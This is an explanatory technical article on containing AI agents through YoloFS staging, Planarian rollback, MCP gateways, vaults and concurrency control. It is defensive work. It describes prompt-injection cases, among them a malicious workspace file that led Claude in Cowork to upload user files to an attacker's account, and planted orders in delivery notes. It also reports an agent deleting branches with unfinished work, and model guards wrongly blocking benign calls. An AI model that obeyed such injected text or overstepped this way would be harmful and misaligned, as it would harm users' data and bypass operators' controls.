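A sandbox limits what a command can do, however the command is written, because the kernel enforces the limits. But 41 reports describe sandboxes that did not suit the work. Some blocked test suites and builds that needed files outside the sandbox. The harness then offered to rerun the command without the sandbox, and after enough of these offers, users turned the sandbox off.

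Zhong and colleagues conclude that the file system should do the checking. Every program, however obscure the command that started it, has to go through the file system to open, change or delete a file. A rule attached to the stock file in the file system therefore covers the editing tool, the shell and the Python script. This is Anderson's requirement that the monitor always be invoked, applied to files. Because every change passes through the file system, it can also record what each command did and reverse it.

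### Following one edit through staging

Undo features inside a harness can miss changes made through the shell. Claude Code saves the state of edited files before each user prompt so that the user can restore them. According to Anthropic, this covers changes that Claude makes with its editing tools, but not changes made by shell commands or files that are symlinks. It also usually leaves out edits by subagents, the helper agents that Claude starts for part of a task. Anthropic recommends version control for anything longer-term, but Git records only chosen files within one project, and an agent with write access can delete the folder that holds its history.

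A more complete method is copy-on-write, which leaves the original files untouched and copies a file only when a program first changes it. OverlayFS, which is part of Linux, does this with two layers that programs see as a single folder. All writes go to the upper layer. Reads come from the lower layer, which holds the original files, unless the upper layer contains a newer version. When a program deletes a file, OverlayFS puts a marker in the upper layer that hides the original. Discarding the upper layer undoes all the changes, including deletions.

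With only two layers, the operator can return to just one earlier state. To save the state after each command, the operator has to freeze the upper layer and stack a new one on top, which adds another layer to search when looking for a file. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, OverlayFS could not handle more than about 50 saved states. Renaming is also slow, because OverlayFS copies the whole file first.

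Their own file system, YoloFS, separates the present from the past. It keeps changed contents in one store, a map in memory from each path to its current contents, and a journal of every change to the map. Normal work needs only the map, so a long history does not slow it down. If A works through YoloFS, its edit to the stock file goes as follows:

1. A's program opens the stock file for writing. YoloFS copies the file into its store, points the path to the copy, and notes in the journal that the path previously led to the original.
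2. The program writes 70. The number goes into the copy. When A reads the file again it finds 70, but the real file still contains 100.
3. The command finishes, and YoloFS takes a snapshot by putting a marker in the journal. It then gives A a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted. If A writes to the stock file again, YoloFS makes a new copy, so the version with 70 remains available.
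4. Suppose A now runs a clean-up script that unexpectedly deletes the delivery notes. The deletion appears in the list after the command. A can return to the snapshot, which YoloFS does by rebuilding the map from the journal. The abandoned changes stay in the journal, so A can go back to them if returning was the mistake.
5. At the end, the user reviews the net changes: the stock file goes from 100 to 70. If the user commits the session, YoloFS puts the new version in place of the original. If the user aborts it, YoloFS discards the copy, and the file has contained 100 all along.

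YoloFS identifies calls from the agent's side and blocks the agent from committing its own changes. If the computer crashes before the review, YoloFS rebuilds the map from the journal and the copies, which are still on disk.

Holding changes back can cause lost updates when agents share files. Until the user commits A's session, B still reads 100. If B has staged its own sale and written 80, committing both sessions overwrites one version of the file with the other, and the stock ends at 70 or 80 instead of 50. YoloFS gives each agent an isolated view and leaves merging their work to other systems. It may make lost updates more likely than direct editing would, because a change can wait hours for review.

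Staging deals with writes. For reads, YoloFS attaches one of five rules to a path: allow, ask, ask before writing, read-only, or deny. A folder's rule applies to everything inside it unless a more specific rule exists. When a program tries to open a file marked "ask", YoloFS pauses the program and shows the user the path and the kind of access requested. The user's answer can become a lasting rule. If the user doesn't answer, YoloFS refuses access.

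Older mechanisms are less flexible. Docker and bubblewrap fix the sandbox's view of the files when it starts, and a program confined by Landlock can only lose access. An operator who uses them has to predict what the task will need.

### What the tests of YoloFS measured

Zhong and colleagues designed 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly does damage, such as a code formatter that deletes documentation or a packaging script that removes the source code. Some commands were readable scripts, and others were compiled programs whose source the agent could not read. The researchers ran Claude Code on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without YoloFS, and gave it no hint to look for damage.

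With YoloFS, the agent noticed the damage and undid it in 8 of the 11 tasks. In the other three, it accepted the changes because they seemed to be part of the task. One script copied the source code to a staging folder and deleted the original, and the agent thought this was a normal part of deployment. The real files remained intact in all three cases because nobody had committed the session.

Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user in one. Copilot also let it happen in 10, with a different exception. Gemini let it happen in nine and failed to run the command in the other two. Codex's sandbox stopped the commands, and Codex then asked for permission to run them outside the sandbox. The request showed the command but not its effects, so the researchers counted this as neither a success nor a failure.

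These projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so the study shows only that information about effects helps an agent correct itself when the list of changes is short. An agent might not notice a missing file in a list of three thousand changes, and neither might a user during the final review. In a separate performance test, one session of work on the Linux kernel left more than 100,000 files to commit, which is too many for a person to read through. The study had no human reviewers, so it cannot show whether people examine a batch of changes at the end more carefully than they answer prompts along the way.

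The second experiment measured convenience on 112 simple tasks, such as copying or deleting one file inside or outside the project. Claude Code completed 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it, while the average number of user interventions fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per task with YoloFS. Copilot averaged 1.3 interventions, Gemini 2.2 and Codex 0.4, and Codex completed every task. YoloFS never prompted the user about work inside the project, because the user could still reverse it. A program stood in for the user and always chose "allow", so the experiment measured how often the user was interrupted but not the quality of the decisions.

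The slowdown was small. Reading and writing a large file took about as long as on an ordinary Linux file system, and committing the 100,000 files took 3.5 seconds longer.

### Restoring processes and remote data

YoloFS restores only files. If a command also started a database server or changed a record in an outside service, going back to an earlier snapshot does not undo that, so the server or record may no longer match the files. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to undo all of these changes together. It saves "statepoints", each covering the sandbox's files, its running processes and the agent's changes to remote services.

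To save a statepoint, Planarian waits for running tool calls to finish, holds back new ones and freezes the sandbox. It then records the memory of each process and takes a copy-on-write snapshot of the files. It cannot freeze a remote service, so it records how far the agent has got in its sequence of calls to that service. All remote calls pass through a proxy, which works out an inverse action to undo each change. To return to a statepoint, Planarian stops the sandbox, carries out the inverse actions in reverse order, restores the files and then restarts the processes from their saved memory.

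After a rollback, Planarian keeps the agent's conversation and adds a note that says the rollback happened and describes the restored state and the previous attempt. Without the note, the agent would still think that files removed by the rollback exist. If Planarian erased the conversation back to the same point, the agent might repeat the mistake. Agents can also use a statepoint to start a second sandbox and try two approaches side by side, but the second sandbox is not allowed to access a remote service unless the service can keep separate versions of its data.

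Saving adds little time because Planarian records only what has changed since the last statepoint and does much of this work during the pauses when the agent waits for the model, which TideSand also uses. Guo and colleagues replayed recorded runs and saved a statepoint after every tool call. On nine system-administration tasks, saving added 1% to the total time, compared with 20% for a version that saved everything each time. On 16 software-building tasks, it added less than 3%, compared with 59%. On 50 database tasks, which included undoing the remote changes, it added 3%.

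Restoring takes longer when the processes are large, because Planarian has to rebuild their memory. In a test with 8 GB of data, it restored files 67 times faster than the full-copy version but memory only 4 times faster. Restoring also discards everything the agent did after the statepoint, including the parts that were right.

Guo and colleagues also found that letting an agent return to earlier statepoints can improve its results. In the game Mario, an agent that could do this scored 15 times as much as one that could not, and in two other games it scored 1.4 times as much. Some of the gain came from something other than going back, since an agent that saved statepoints but never returned to them also beat the plain agent, perhaps because saving altered the game's timing. Games reward repeated attempts more than most office work does, so the overhead figures are more useful to an operator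 than these scores.

The remote part is a prototype that supports only SQL databases. For each change, the proxy saves the old rows, makes the change and records which rows it affected, all in a single transaction. It rejects any request it cannot make reversible. It also assumes that nobody else is changing the same data, which is not true when A and B share a database. Suppose the stock figure is in that database, A lowers it from 100 to 70, and B then lowers it from 70 to 50. Undoing A's sale by restoring the old row would set the stock to 100, but the correct figure is 80 because B's 20 units are still gone.

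### Orders already placed and secrets already read

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offer any kind of rollback. That count includes systems that just revert a stored fact. Even fewer can undo an effect in the outside world, such as a payment.

Suppose A stages the change from 100 to 70, places the order for 30 units, and the user then rejects the session. The rollback correctly restores the file to 100, but the warehouse still ships the goods, so the file overstates the stock by 30. The operator could avoid this by holding the order until the user has accepted the file changes, but that would slow the sale. Planarian's rule would block the order altogether unless the ordering system had a way to cancel it, and cancelling helps only before the goods leave the warehouse.

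Reading a secret changes no file, so a rollback cannot undo it, and YoloFS therefore asks the user before the file opens. A simpler precaution is to keep secrets out of mounted folders. MinIO advises against leaving them in a settings file in the workspace. In its product, a program outside the sandbox fetches the permitted secrets and passes them to the agent's process when that process starts. This protects every secret the agent was not given, but it does less for the others, because the process holds them in readable form. A credential that stays with the gateway, by contrast, never enters the sandbox.

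Planarian's rollback does not remove a secret that has entered the agent's conversation, because Planarian deliberately keeps the conversation. The owner has to revoke the secret and issue a new one.

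## How tool calls pass through a gateway

Rolling back a tool call cannot recall a shipment or make a leaked password secret again, so the gateway gives the operator a check that runs before such a call takes effect.

### One order in eight steps

Suppose the wholesaler stocks the same product from several suppliers, so each order states whose goods the warehouse should ship, along with the product, the quantity and the customer. Agent A's order for 30 units goes through the gateway like this:

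1. Before the first model query, the harness asks the gateway which tools A may use. The gateway lists "orders" but leaves out, for example, a tool that changes prices. Without this step, the model sees tools it doesn't need, and each extra tool description is another text that could contain planted instructions.
2. The model emits the call, and the gateway identifies the session from a token attached to the request. Otherwise it could not tell A from the reporting agent and would have to give both the same rights.
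3. The gateway compares the arguments with the tool's schema, a formal description of the fields and the values they accept. If nobody checks this, a quantity of −30 reaches the ordering system, and the outcome depends on how that system handles nonsense.
4. The gateway applies the operator's policy to the caller and the arguments. Without a policy, any well-formed order goes through, including one for 3,000 units.
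5. Only now does the gateway fetch the ordering system's credential from the vault. If the gateway didn't do this, the credential would have to be in the harness or the sandbox, closer to any injected instructions.
6. The gateway forwards the order to a fixed address, with an identifier that marks it as one particular order. If A could choose the address, it could send the credential to a stranger. If the identifier were missing, a repeated request would look like a second order.
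7. The gateway inspects the reply before A's model reads it. An uninspected reply can carry a prompt injection.
8. The gateway completes a log entry with the caller, the arguments, the decision and the outcome. Without the log, nobody can trace a wrong shipment to its cause. The entry has to exist before step 6, because a crash after forwarding would otherwise leave a shipment with no record.

Shortening the tool list does not restrict the agent by itself, since a model can call an unlisted tool if it has seen the name elsewhere. *Advanced authentication and authorization for MCP Gateway* (Red Hat, 2025) describes a design that therefore checks permissions twice. An identity provider, the service that manages user accounts, stores a role for every tool a person may use. When the agent asks for the list, the gateway writes the permitted names into a signed record that expires after five minutes.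 The component that compiles the list verifies the signature and removes any tool the record does not name. When the agent calls a tool, the gateway checks for that tool's role before forwarding the call.

Anthropic recommends inspecting replies live, although this adds delay and misses some attacks. Once a poisoned reply has led an agent to send data away, the log shows only a successful, authorised call, so a later check would find nothing suspicious. A small, fast model can do the inspection. Replies need inspecting even if the tool itself has been vetted, because a trustworthy connector to a code-hosting site still delivers whatever a stranger wrote in a project's introduction. For "orders", the gateway can take a simpler precaution and discard everything in the reply except the order number and status, which are all the agent needs.

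*AGENTAO* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness with built-in permission checks and gives a test of whether a log is complete. Every executed call needs three events in the order *e*<sub>d</sub> ≺ *e*<sub>s</sub> ≺ *e*<sub>t</sub>, where *e*<sub>d</sub> is the permission decision, *e*<sub>s</sub> the start and *e*<sub>t</sub> the end, whether the call succeeded or failed. If the log has a start but no end, the call may or may not have taken effect.

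### A policy for the "orders" tool

A policy that limits the size of an order and the choice of supplier takes a few lines:

```
tool "orders"
  allow when
    caller   is agent-A or agent-B
    quantity is from 1 to 50
    supplier is "Northgate" or "Halden"
  otherwise refuse
```

A calls the tool to order 30 units from Northgate. All three conditions hold, so the gateway fetches the credential and forwards the order. Suppose instead that a planted sentence in a delivery note leads A to order 3,000 units from Northgate. The caller and supplier are acceptable but the quantity is not, so the gateway refuses the call, logs the refusal and does not fetch the credential. The planted sentence has no effect on this decision, however persuasive it is, because the gateway checks only the call against the policy.

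A then has to learn that the order failed. According to Anthropic's *Permission policies*, an agent in the company's hosted service receives an error result stating that it was denied permission to use the tool, and the session continues. Agentao also tells the model not to try the same action another way. The model may not follow that instruction, so the sandbox still has to block other routes to the ordering system.

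The last line of the policy follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. Agentao follows this principle only in part. It first refuses any action on a fixed list of dangerous actions, then any change in read-only mode, then anything prohibited for the current run. After that, it applies the first matching rule from the host application or the chosen mode. Checking prohibitions first stops a broad permission from overriding a narrow ban. Anthropic documents a similar safeguard in Claude Code, where a deny rule holds even if a hook has approved the call. But if no rule matches in Agentao, a registered tool runs unless someone has marked it as needing confirmation, so forgetting to write a rule can let a call through.

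The small policy also has gaps. For example, it allows sixty separate orders of 50 units, which also add up to 3,000. The gateway could prevent this by enforcing a daily total, perhaps 200 units for A and B together, but it would then have to keep a count and update it correctly when both agents order at once.

The policy also doesn't account for how much stock there is. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system of formally verified checks on tool calls, classifies forbidden calls by the kind of check needed to catch them. A call with a missing field violates the schema. An order for 30 units when only 20 remain is well formed but conflicts with the current state, so the check has to look up the stock. If the wholesaler requires a credit check before each order, the gateway has to check what A has already done. Other calls, such as an order from a banned supplier, are always forbidden, even if the user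 approves them.

Checks on the current state matter because many tools accept any well-formed request. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), 78% of an agent's failures on a low-cost model were silent, meaning the tool reported no error but the data ended up in the wrong state. The researchers added checks that read the database before each write, and the success rate rose by 19.2 percentage points on the 26 of 50 tasks where the checks intervened. With GPT-5.2, a stronger model that OpenAI has since replaced, overall success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers ran that test only once.

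A policy should also depend on facts that the gateway can verify. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, a customer-support agent may send a reply automatically if the call includes a confidence value of at least 0.9. The model supplies that value, so a manipulated model could write 0.95.

A person or another model can make decisions that an operator cannot express as a rule. Anthropic's hosted service can run a tool freely, ask for approval each time, or evaluate each call automatically. By default, it asks for approval to run MCP tools, so that a tool a server adds later cannot run unnoticed. The automatic evaluation considers what the user has asked for, and treats user messages, but not tool results or web pages, as evidence of this. If the wholesaler forwarded customers' emails to A as user messages, a customer's wording could get an order approved. Anthropic advises requiring approval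 for any tool that someone whose text is forwarded this way should not be able to trigger without review.

### MCP and its authorization rules

MCP, the common format for these calls, has spread quickly. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of MCP's software kits, four times as many as at the start of the year.

A common format does not settle who may make a call. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional, so a server can comply with MCP and still accept orders from anyone. Servers that restrict access over the web should follow OAuth 2.1, a standard for issuing limited tokens so that programs don't need the user's password. It works in this order:

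1. The client (here the harness or the gateway) calls the server without a token. The server refuses, and tells the client where to get a token and which scopes it needs. A scope is a named permission, such as "create orders".
2. The client sends the user to an authorization server, naming the tool server it wants to use. The user agrees to the access.
3. The client receives a token for that tool server and attaches it to every request.
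4. The tool server checks that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for this server. It must reject tokens meant for any other.

Suppose A also uses a weather service to plan deliveries. If the ordering server skipped the last check, a dishonest weather server could take the token A sends it and use it to place orders. A related rule in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids a server from passing the client's token on to the service behind it, so a gateway needs a separate token for the ordering system. In Red Hat's design, the gateway gets one by sending the user's token to the identity provider, which returns a replacement that works only at the target server.

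If a call needs a scope the token lacks, the server names the missing scope and the client can request a new token. Under the rules, the client should also request its earlier scopes so that it doesn't lose access it still needs. An agent can therefore start with few rights, but a long-running one may collect the rights for every task it has done. Starting each task with a fresh token avoids this.

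The July 2026 version also removed sessions from the protocol. Previously, a server could issue a session identifier at the start and use it to recognise the client. Now every request must be complete in itself, so any copy of a server can answer it. Nwodo and Garg (2026) warn that if a company relied on the session to carry the user's identity or permissions, its gateway must now establish both for each request.

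Servers that need to remember something between calls can issue an identifier, such as a basket number, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The model can read and alter this number, so the server should check that the basket belongs to the caller. Under the Model Context Protocol, tool lists no longer vary by connection, and a new label indicates whether clients may share a stored list between users (*Key Changes*, 2026). A gateway that tailors the list to each user has to label it as private, or one user's harness might receive another user's list.

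These rules do not apply to local servers that the harness starts as programs on its own machine. Such servers take their credentials from their environment, and *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) places them inside the same trust boundary as the application that starts them. They are easier to audit in one respect, because a company can read a local tool's code and pin its version, while a remote tool's operator can change the tool's behaviour at any time after the company approves it. Anthropic advises trying unreviewed remote tools on fake data first. But reading a local tool's code shows only what the tool could do. If the harness starts the tool directly, its actions don't pass through the gateway, so the gateway's log does not record them.

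### Keeping credentials in a vault

In Managed Agents, the operator stores the ordering system's credential in a vault and links the vault to A's session. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* explains that each credential is stored under an MCP server's address and that no interface returns the secret. When A calls "orders", the proxy exchanges the session's token for the credential stored under that server's address. The ordering system would not accept the session token itself. OpenAI's agent service uses the same arrangement of vaults and sessions.

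The service periodically looks up credentials again, so withdrawing one takes effect even in sessions that are already running, but a change to the permission policy applies only to sessions created afterwards. An operator who wants to stop a running agent from placing orders should withdraw the credential or end the session.

When a sandbox starts, Anthropic's service uses the code repository's token to copy the code into the sandbox and to configure Git's connection to the repository. The agent can then fetch code and submit changes without handling the token.

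Some programs in the sandbox read a key from an environment variable, a named setting that a program reads when it starts. The service gives them a meaningless placeholder and replaces it with the real key after a request leaves the sandbox. The operator can limit the replacement to certain hosts and to the request's headers, which usually carry the key. Anthropic considers the request body riskier because the agent often builds the body from the content it is working on.

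A program that calculates a digital signature from the key will produce an invalid signature, because it has only the placeholder. The service also makes this substitution only in outgoing requests, so if a program exchanges its key for a temporary token, the token comes back into the sandbox in readable form. Anthropic recommends making the exchange outside the sandbox and storing the token in the vault.

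### Confused deputies and approved domains

A vault stops an agent from stealing a credential, but the agent can still use the credential through the gateway, and someone else may be directing the agent. The programmer Norm Hardy described this kind of problem in 1988 and called the misused program a confused deputy. His example was a compiler that had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. The folder also held the billing records. When a user told the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote the records. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it used its own permission to carry out the user's request.

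A becomes a confused deputy if it places an order by following an instruction in a delivery note. A tool server can become one too. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) notes that in MCP systems, the service behind a tool server receives only the server's identity, not which agent made the call or why. If the reporting agent reached the server for "orders", the ordering system would receive a request from a trusted server and ship the goods.

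The remedy is to check the original caller's rights on every call and, where possible, pass on the caller's identity. Red Hat's replacement tokens keep the user's identity but limit the token's use. Some systems cannot accept such a token, however. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes companies where one system uses OAuth, another accepts only a fixed key, and some requests come from scheduled programs with no user present. If A and B share a fixed key, the ordering system cannot distinguish their requests, so the gateway is the last place that can apply different rules to each.

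Anthropic learned a related lesson when an outside party reported a flaw in Cowork. The virtual machine could contact only approved domains, including Anthropic's API, which Cowork needs to work. A malicious file in the user's workspace contained instructions and an API key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The network proxy allowed the upload because its destination was on the approved list.

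Approving the domain had allowed every function available there, including uploads to other people's accounts. Anthropic now treats each entry on a list of approved domains as a grant of capabilities. It fixed the flaw with a proxy inside the virtual machine that rejects requests to Anthropic's API unless they carry the session's own token. The proxy runs there because Anthropic's servers cannot tell Cowork's requests apart from those of any other customer. The fix controls which account a request uses, but what the request may do there still depends on the session token's rights. Anthropic keeps those rights narrow and can revoke the token separately from the user's own credentials.

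A gateway reads the tool's name and arguments and applies rules to them, so it can distinguish an order for 30 units from one for 3,000. An ordinary network proxy can't, because both orders go to the same address. But the gateway governs only the calls that reach it. If code in A's sandbox could contact the ordering system directly, it would bypass the gateway's policy, although it would still need a credential. The operator therefore needs network rules that leave the gateway as the only route.

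### Fixed rules and model-based guards

Checking a call against fixed rules takes milliseconds or less, which is negligible for an agent that waits seconds for its model. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) timed a file copy, consisting of one read and one write, at 2.28 milliseconds without checks. A list of permitted actions added at most 0.1 milliseconds, and a more elaborate controller added about 0.3. A third system, ChainCaps, which runs its policy inside the tool server, added 7 to 8 milliseconds.

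Asking a model to approve tool calls slows the agent. *ToolFence* (2026) avoids this delay for most calls by preparing a blueprint of the calls and arguments that a task should need. Calls that match the blueprint run immediately, and a separate model reviews only the others. On 200 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks on agents, tasks took an average of 10.3 seconds with ToolFence and 6.3 seconds without a defence. CaMeL, a defence in which the model writes its plan as code for a restricted interpreter, took 81.7 seconds because it queries the model repeatedly.

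Model-based guards also block legitimate work more often. *TACT-Bench* (2026) tested three guards on an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One used fixed rules, and the other two used a model to judge each call that would change data.

| Guard | Calls checked | Calls blocked | Benign cases wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 232 | 3 | 0% |
| Model, "checklist" version | 264 | 51 | 8.2% |
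| Model, "raw" version | 244 | 21 | 4.3% |

The two model-based guards added an average of 0.91 and 0.69 model calls per task. The fixed rules added none, but someone had to derive them by hand from the written policy. The rules made no errors on benign cases, but they blocked only three calls, so they had few chances to block one wrongly. They may still have missed violations.

*NOMOS* (2026) reduces the manual work by compiling written policies into checks on tool calls. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, attacks succeeded 46.5% of the time against an undefended agent using a Gemma model and 44.1% against one using a Llama model. With the compiled rules, the benchmark counted no successful attacks in these tasks. Some injected payments still went through to payees the user already knew, but the benchmark did not count these. The protection also depends on what the policy forbids. In another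 set of tasks, the Llama agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had mentioned, because the policy did not forbid it. The wholesaler's policy has the same weakness, because an injected order for 50 units from Northgate complies with every rule.

Tighter rules can close such gaps, but they also interfere with legitimate work. In *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, two stricter policies prevented unwanted copying of sensitive data. Both also blocked the agent from sending an unrelated note after it had read something sensitive, and from making a legitimate copy to a private destination. The wholesaler could lower its limit to 20 units, but A would then need a person's approval for its ordinary sale of 30.

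### Gateway products

Companies can buy or download a gateway instead of building one. *GatewayBench* (2026) compares seven gateways for MCP, including the open-source agentgateway and Amazon's AgentCore. All of them combine several tool servers behind one address. Some keep the tools grouped by server and give the model special tools for finding the ones it needs, so it doesn't have to read hundreds of descriptions. If two servers both offer a tool called "orders", the gateway has to distinguish between them, or A's order could go to the wrong company.

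In *Three Key Operational Patterns You Need to Prevent MCP Horror Stories*, Liu (2026), a product manager at the software company Docker, recommends central control through a gateway that has a catalogue of approved servers, gives different teams different tools, and logs every call. Liu describes an engineer who installed an unapproved server that leaked their company's code and keys, and there was no log to show how. A catalogue would have blocked that server if the gateway had been the only route to it.

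In Liu's other case, a developer asked an agent to tidy a code repository through an approved connector. The agent merged proposed changes, closed open issues and deleted branches, some containing unfinished work that existed nowhere else. It had permission for all of these actions. Liu argues that limits in the sandbox would have prevented the deletion. Those limits could have protected the copy on the developer's machine, but the merges and closed issues took effect on a remote service, where only the gateway's policy or the service's own permissions could have stopped them.

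NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs an existing agent inside a protected runtime, so that the agent's own code does not have to be secure. Pirch and colleagues tested NemoClaw alongside OpenClaw and found that NemoClaw still mixed trusted and untrusted text in one model context. A wrapper can limit the damage from a confused agent, but it does not make that confusion less likely.

### Retries, duplicate orders and outages

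Suppose the gateway forwards A's order for 30 units and the connection drops before the reply arrives. The ordering system may have booked the order, may still be working on it, or may never have received it. The warehouse may ship 60 units if the gateway sends the order again, or none if it gives up.

An idempotency key is a unique identifier that keeps a repeated request from placing a second order. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. The gateway attaches the same key to the first request and to every repeat. When the ordering system books an order, it stores the key and its reply with the order. If the same key arrives again, the system returns the stored reply and ships nothing.

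This works only if the details are right:

- The harness or the gateway should create the key and log it before the first attempt, so that a replacement can reuse it after a crash.
- The ordering system has to save the key and the order in one indivisible step. If it crashed between the two, it could book the repeat as a new order.
- If a known key arrives with a different quantity, the system should refuse it, because one of the two requests must be wrong.
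- The key should come from something stable, such as the customer's order number. If A's model sees an error and decides to order again, it produces a new tool call, and a key based on the tool call would not match the first one.

If the ordering system does not support such keys, the gateway can keep its own list of forwarded orders. But the list cannot show whether an order that got no response went through, so the gateway has to look the order up in the ordering system or ask a person before trying again.

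MCP does not solve this for the wholesaler. InfoQ's *Stateless MCP Removes Session Affinity Requirements for AWS Server Deployments* (2026) notes that the July version leaves retries and idempotency to other layers. That version also makes some repeated calls routine. If a server needs a confirmation before it can finish, it returns a question, and the client resends the original call with the answer. An ordering server must therefore wait for the confirmation before booking anything.

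All orders depend on the gateway, so an outage stops both agents from selling. They can still edit the stock file, so it may stop matching the warehouse. The gateway should refuse calls when its policy service or its log is unavailable, since an unchecked order may be worse than a late one. Running several copies of the gateway makes an outage less likely, and this is easier now that MCP has removed sessions. But the copies must share a record of daily totals and idempotency keys. If each of three copies kept its own count, A and B could order 600 units a day despite a limit of 200.

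A break-in would be worse than an outage, because the gateway can use every credential hidden from the agents. In Red Hat's example configuration, the gateway reads all users' vault entries with one shared token, so an attacker who took over the gateway could read those entries too. The wholesaler could limit the damage by running a separate gateway for payments that can access only the payment credentials.

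## What goes wrong when agents change the same files

The gateway checks orders, but A and B edit the stock file through their mounts, so the gateway cannot stop them from overwriting each other's changes.

### Read, generate, write

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) models an agent's work as operations with three phases. First, the agent reads some stored values and the list of available tools. Then the language model generates the agent's next action, which can take seconds or minutes. Finally, the agent writes its results to the store in one indivisible step. In Khan's framework, other agents can change the stored values during the generation phase, so the action may be based on outdated values.

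Whether A's sale of 30 units and B's sale of 20 end in a lost update depends on how these phases overlap. If A finishes before B starts, B reads 70 and writes 50. If B goes first, A reads 80 and also writes 50. Two reads and two writes can happen in six different sequences, given that each agent reads before it writes. Two of these are the orderly ones just described. In the other four, both agents read before either one writes, so one sale disappears from the file. For example:

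| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Stock file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads 100 | | 100 |
| 2 | | reads 100 | 100 |
| 3 | writes 70 | | 70 |
| 4 | | writes 80 | 80 |

If A writes last instead, the file shows 70 units. The warehouse ships 50 units in either case, so the file overstates the stock by 20 or 30, and the next agent may sell goods the warehouse no longer has.

### Why slow inference matters

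Ordinary programs can lose updates in the same way, but they leave much less time between reading and writing. Suppose other agents write to the file at random, at an average rate *r*. The chance that at least one write lands in a gap of length *T* is

*P* = 1 − exp(−*rT*)

This follows from dividing the gap into *n* short slices, each with a chance of about *rT*/*n* of containing a write. The chance that none contains a write is (1 − *rT*/*n*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which approaches exp(−*rT*) as the slices get shorter.

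With one write every ten minutes and a gap of two minutes, *rT* is 0.2 and *P* is about 18%. A database transaction, a group of reads and writes that takes effect as a unit, might last five milliseconds, so at the same rate of writing its risk is about 0.0008%, or one in 120,000. More agents also raise the risk. If ten of them each write every ten minutes, the chance of a change during the two-minute gap is 86%.

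The formula assumes that writes arrive independently of each other and of A's work, at a constant average rate, and that each one changes something A has read. Real agents often break these assumptions. Collisions are more likely than the formula predicts when a harness starts five agents on parts of one job, because they read and write at similar times, and less likely when agents take turns.

*P* is also only the chance of a change, and many changes are harmless. If someone adds a note about the shelf where the goods are stored, A can still safely order 30 units. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested this on a database with scripted agents that paused for a fixed time before writing. Up to 16 other programs each changed records about 20 times a second, at random moments. A change occurred in the gap on 0 to 79% of attempts, depending on the settings.

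With 16 writers and a pause of 0.3 seconds between reading and writing, 66% of unchecked writes were unsafe when a tenth of the changes were harmless, and 38.5% when half were harmless. The share of attempts in which the record changed during the pause was almost the same in both cases. Reading the record again just before writing cut the gap to a fraction of a millisecond, and at most 0.2% of writes were then unsafe at any setting. These writers were far busier than most offices, so the percentages would not apply to a wholesaler. But the results show that the risk depends on both the length of the gap and whether the changes affect the decision.

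### Types of anomaly

An agent can read a half-written file even when only one other agent is writing to it. If A's program rewrites a long stock list line by line, B may read it when the first half is new and the second half is old or missing. Khan's model excludes this problem by assuming that writes are indivisible, and a mount that uploads each file in one step, like MinIO's, prevents it in practice. Indivisible writes do not prevent a lost update, however, because the versions containing 70 and 80 are both complete files.

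A lost update requires two writers who start from the same old version of the same object, but a stale read can do harm even if the agent never writes to the object it read. For example, agent A reads that 100 units are in stock, agent B's sales then reduce the stock to 20, and A orders 30 units based on the old figure. The warehouse cannot fill the order, even though the stock file is correct.

A stale dependency occurs when an agent uses a current value that later changes. Suppose A lowers the stock in a file from 100 to 70, B writes a restocking plan based on the new figure, and the user then rejects A's session, which restores the file to 100. B's plan still assumes a stock of 70. Rereading the file before writing the plan would not have helped, because the figure had not changed yet. Someone has to find the work that relied on the withdrawn value and any later work that relied on B's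 plan.

Tool calls can take effect out of order even with a single agent. LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, starts all the tool calls from one model reply at the same time. Khan gave models a five-step job that began with creating a database and ended with sending live traffic to it, using stand-in tools with different delays. GPT-4o mini requested the steps in the right order, but in 22 of 30 runs they took effect in a different order, and traffic could go live before the database existed. The conversation still listed the results in the order requested, so a developer reading it would not have noticed. Claude Haiku 4.5 requested one step at a time and never had the problem. Running the calls one after another prevented the problem for every model.

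Khan's catalogue contains five anomalies:

- Stale generation happens when another agent changes a value between an agent's read and its write.
- A phantom tool is one that disappears after the agent has chosen it, for example because the operator withdraws "orders" while A is generating a call.
- A causal cascade is a stale dependency on work that somebody has undone.
- Tool-effect reordering is the problem in LangGraph described above.
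- A split view occurs when the store has several copies and two agents read different values from them.

The formal condition for stale generation by agent A is

*t*<sub>read</sub>(A) < *t*<sub>write</sub>(B) < *t*<sub>write</sub>(A)

where B writes something that A has read, and B's value differs from the one A read. A does not have to write to the same object. Khan treats the lost update as a more basic failure, which belongs to systems with no protection at all. The anomalies are versions of ones long known from databases. Khan's main contribution is software for detecting and preventing them, with machine-checked proofs.

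### Serializability

In databases, simultaneous work is considered correct if it is serializable, meaning it ends with the same result as doing the tasks one at a time in some order. A and B's two sales would leave 50 units in either order, so work that leaves 70 or 80 is not serializable.

Serializability allows any order, even if different orders give different results. If 40 units remain and the customers want 30 and 20, one sale must fail, and it can be either. Serializability also does not guarantee that the work is right, since an agent that subtracts incorrectly would make the same error working alone.

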